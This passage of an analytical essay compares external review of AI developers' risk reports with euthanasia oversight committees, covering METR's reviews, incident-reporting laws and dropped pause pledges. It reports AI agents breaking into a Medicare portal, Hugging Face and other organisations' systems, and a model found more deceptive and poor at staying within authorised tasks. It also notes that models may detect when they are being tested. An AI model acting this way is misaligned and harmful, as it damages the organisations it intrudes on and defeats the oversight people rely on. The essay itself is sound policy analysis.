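| Set a capability threshold | The model can help to develop a new weapon | Forecast, and a choice about how early to act |
| Test the model | People attempt related tasks with and without its help | Measurement |
| Add safeguards | Filters block dangerous requests | Measurement of how often they fail |
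| Write a risk report | The company estimates the remaining risk | Expert estimate |
| Decide whether to train, use or release the model | The company accepts the remaining risk or refuses it | Value judgment |

Even if everyone agreed that a new model had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster within a year, someone would still have to decide whether to release it. They would have to weigh the risk against benefits such as the medical research the model could speed up, and decide whether the company's income should count at all. At present the company decides, although most of the people at risk are not its customers. In assisted dying, by contrast, the patient who made the request bears most of the risk of a mistake.

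### METR's review of the August report

Anthropic's argument about misalignment consists of eight claims. These include that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities and that severe misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely. Another is that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from known misalignment. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may detect that they are being tested more often than it believes. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February, though it thought the evidence could still support the earlier rating.

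METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or black out parts of it, but did neither. METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments on a draft, but none affected the conclusions.

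METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If Anthropic would probably have rated the risk "low" even if it had been higher, outsiders can learn little from the rating.

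Dutch euthanasia committees ask whether a doctor gave good enough reasons for her judgment, and they may accept a judgment they would not have made themselves. METR, by contrast, accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found the reasons for it too weak.

In the spring, METR (2026) also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026)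 also based its agreement partly on weeks of public use without a major incident.

Evidence of this kind is useful, but it arrives too late to inform the decision to release the model. It is also a poor guide to the next model, which may be capable enough to succeed where the last one failed. METR's main reason for agreeing in October, the model's limited ability, has the same weakness. Limited ability is the strongest part of the case for safety because outsiders can test what a model is able to do much more easily than they can establish what it would do if nobody were watching. But Anthropic is working to make its models more capable, which would remove that part of the case.

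### What the public version left out

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested. An outsider who had read only the public version would have had no way to know that they were trusting the monitoring too much.

Anthropic also withheld figures on automated research. In the public report, it put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company added "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In the private version, Anthropic also said its estimate was more likely too high than too low. One of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97, by METR's calculation. "Less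 than two" is accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR had much better access for this second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader could hardly have reached that conclusion from the published report.

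The public could not follow METR's reasoning either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the review, Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because publishing how a company speeds up its research might help others take the same risks. METR could state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that it could not show the evidence. Readers therefore have to trust METR, much as relatives have to trust a Dutch committee that clears a doctor without giving reasons.

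SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and too little independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such close ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The Belgian co-chair whose commission reviewed his own case had a more direct conflict of interest, but both problems arise because people who know a field well tend to know one another.

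Anthropic has since given METR more access. According to the editor Kanehiro Akinai (2026), six METR staff have been able to use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors since October 2026, with company hardware and a place to work at Anthropic. Anthropic has no veto over what they publish about risk. This partly answers one of Gyges's objections, but it does not give METR the power to stop anything, and working side by side may strengthen social ties between the two groups.

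Independent reviewers could still be wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to do well on such tests. METR also found that much of the evidence Anthropic had blacked out could plausibly be read in more than one way, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about what it showed overall.

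### A breach that Australia learned of months later

Risk reports are forecasts, and one way to check them is to count what goes wrong, but this works only if someone reports it. In June 2026 an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of the breach until September, as Information Age (2026) reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

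Two American states have set much shorter deadlines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. According to *New York RAISE Act*, in the trade publication The Paypers (2026), the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. That maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered.

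California's deadline probably would not have helped Australia. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as, roughly, a death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in with minor effects probably meets none of these conditions. Even if it did, OpenAI would have had to inform California's emergency services office, not the portal's owner.

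Both deadlines also start only when the developer knows about the incident. In July 2026, Anthropic announced three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' actions in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, which the search had missed. Staff noticed the missing transcripts only in August, while preparing files for METR. Even under a 72-hour deadline, this incident could have gone unreported for about seven months.

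Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and this turned up the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The earlier search had therefore found three of the four known incidents, a sensitivity of 75%, or less if the larger search also missed some. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing figures that let outsiders calculate this, which no assisted dying committee has done. But the company ran both searches itself and used its own model for the second.

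Researchers had a list of deaths from another source, so they could estimate how many assisted deaths Flemish doctors had not reported. For AI break-ins, the nearest equivalent is the records kept by the people whose systems an agent entered. A government could collect records of the intrusions that hospitals, banks and public bodies notice, trace as many as possible to AI agents, and compare them with what developers reported. This would miss intrusions that nobody noticed, and tracing an intrusion to a particular company's agent may require that company's help.

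From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year. It is the first state law to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). An auditor could establish whether a company ran the tests it had promised and whether its risk report left out an unfavorable result. But if the audit uses the developer's own framework as its standard, a company that has promised little could pass easily.

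### The promise to pause

In the original version of its framework, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quotes, Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's fuller argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

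This may be true, but outsiders can hardly test it, because it depends on what competitors would have done and how much safer Anthropic's models are than theirs. It also supports what a company under commercial pressure would want to do anyway. A doctor who doubted that a patient qualified for euthanasia could likewise argue that a less careful colleague would accept if she refused. Dutch law does not allow this excuse, because every doctor must meet the due care criteria whatever her colleagues do. The excuse is stronger for an AI developer, because no authority holds its competitors to a common standard.

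The AI commentator Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. A promise to pause alone is needed mainly when competitors do not pause, yet Anthropic withdrew its promise because competitors were not pausing. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin later included the decision in a list of nine criticisms of the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had made many sacrifices for safety in the past year, such as adopting strict safeguards against biological weapons and supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular. He defended the change to the framework as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

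Anthropic announced the change, so it resembles a parliament amending its law more than a doctor quietly stretching a criterion. Anthropic publishes each version of its policy, with the changes marked in the recent ones, so anyone can see what it altered. Nobody can track changes in Belgian doctors' understanding of "unbearable" that way. But a developer writes the rule, applies it and profits from the result, whereas a parliament that widens a criterion does not perform euthanasia. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and by August the company had also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Some of these revisions may have made the policy stricter or clearer, but an annual auditor would still have to check which version applied on the day of each decision.

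### Models that companies held back

Companies have also delayed models when no binding promise required it. According to *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), from the newsletter X-Risk Daily, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model, which had crossed the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. X-Risk Daily also reported that OpenAI slowed its development of models more generally eleven days later, after one of its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

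In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, explained that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

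Anthropic then delayed training on its own, although it had stopped promising to do so. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

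These decisions are evidence that safety tests sometimes affect what companies do. GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case, because OpenAI gave up a planned release after a poor result. The decisions are weaker evidence that companies hold back the right models, because outsiders learn of the delays a company announces but don't know which models it should have delayed. It is also hard to judge whether six weeks was enough. That depends on how much safety work Anthropic can do in that time, which it is best placed to estimate. It also depends on how much risk the rest of the world should bear in the meantime, and Anthropic has no special authority on that question.

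### How far the comparison with assisted dying goes

METR's October reviewers were in much the same position as a Dutch committee, because both relied on a file written by the party under review. They could notice a gap in the argument or a contradiction in the evidence, but could not expect to find a problem the author had missed. The staff who now work inside Anthropic are closer to the Dutch consultant, who sees the patient in person. They may come across things that nobody thought to put in a report, as Anthropic did when it gathered transcripts for METR.

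Outsiders can study each AI developer far more closely than a committee can study a doctor, because there are so few developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside the companies that build them, involved four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But unlike a Dutch committee, which does not depend on any one doctor's goodwill, a reviewer of AI developers has a reason to stay on good terms with each company, because losing access to one means losing a large part of the evidence.

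The larger difference is that no AI system has yet caused the kind of catastrophe that the risk reports are about, so there is no base rate, or record of how often one happens. The rule that set an upper limit on undetected coercion shows that a clean record proves little here. If developers had released 60 powerful models without a catastrophe, and everyone would have noticed one, the highest plausible rate would be 3 ÷ 60, or 5% per model, which is still high. Even this limit assumes that the next model will be like the earlier ones, but developers build new models to be more capable.

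Review after the fact is also much less useful for preventing AI catastrophes. The Dutch committees could learn from a series of failed drips, but waiting for several AI catastrophes to learn from would be unacceptable. Smaller incidents, such as the break-ins of 2026, are the best available substitute because they happen often enough for researchers to count them. If developers had to report all such incidents, not only those that meet SB 53's definition, researchers could see whether they were becoming more common as models improved, but would still have to guess how many to expect for every catastrophe.
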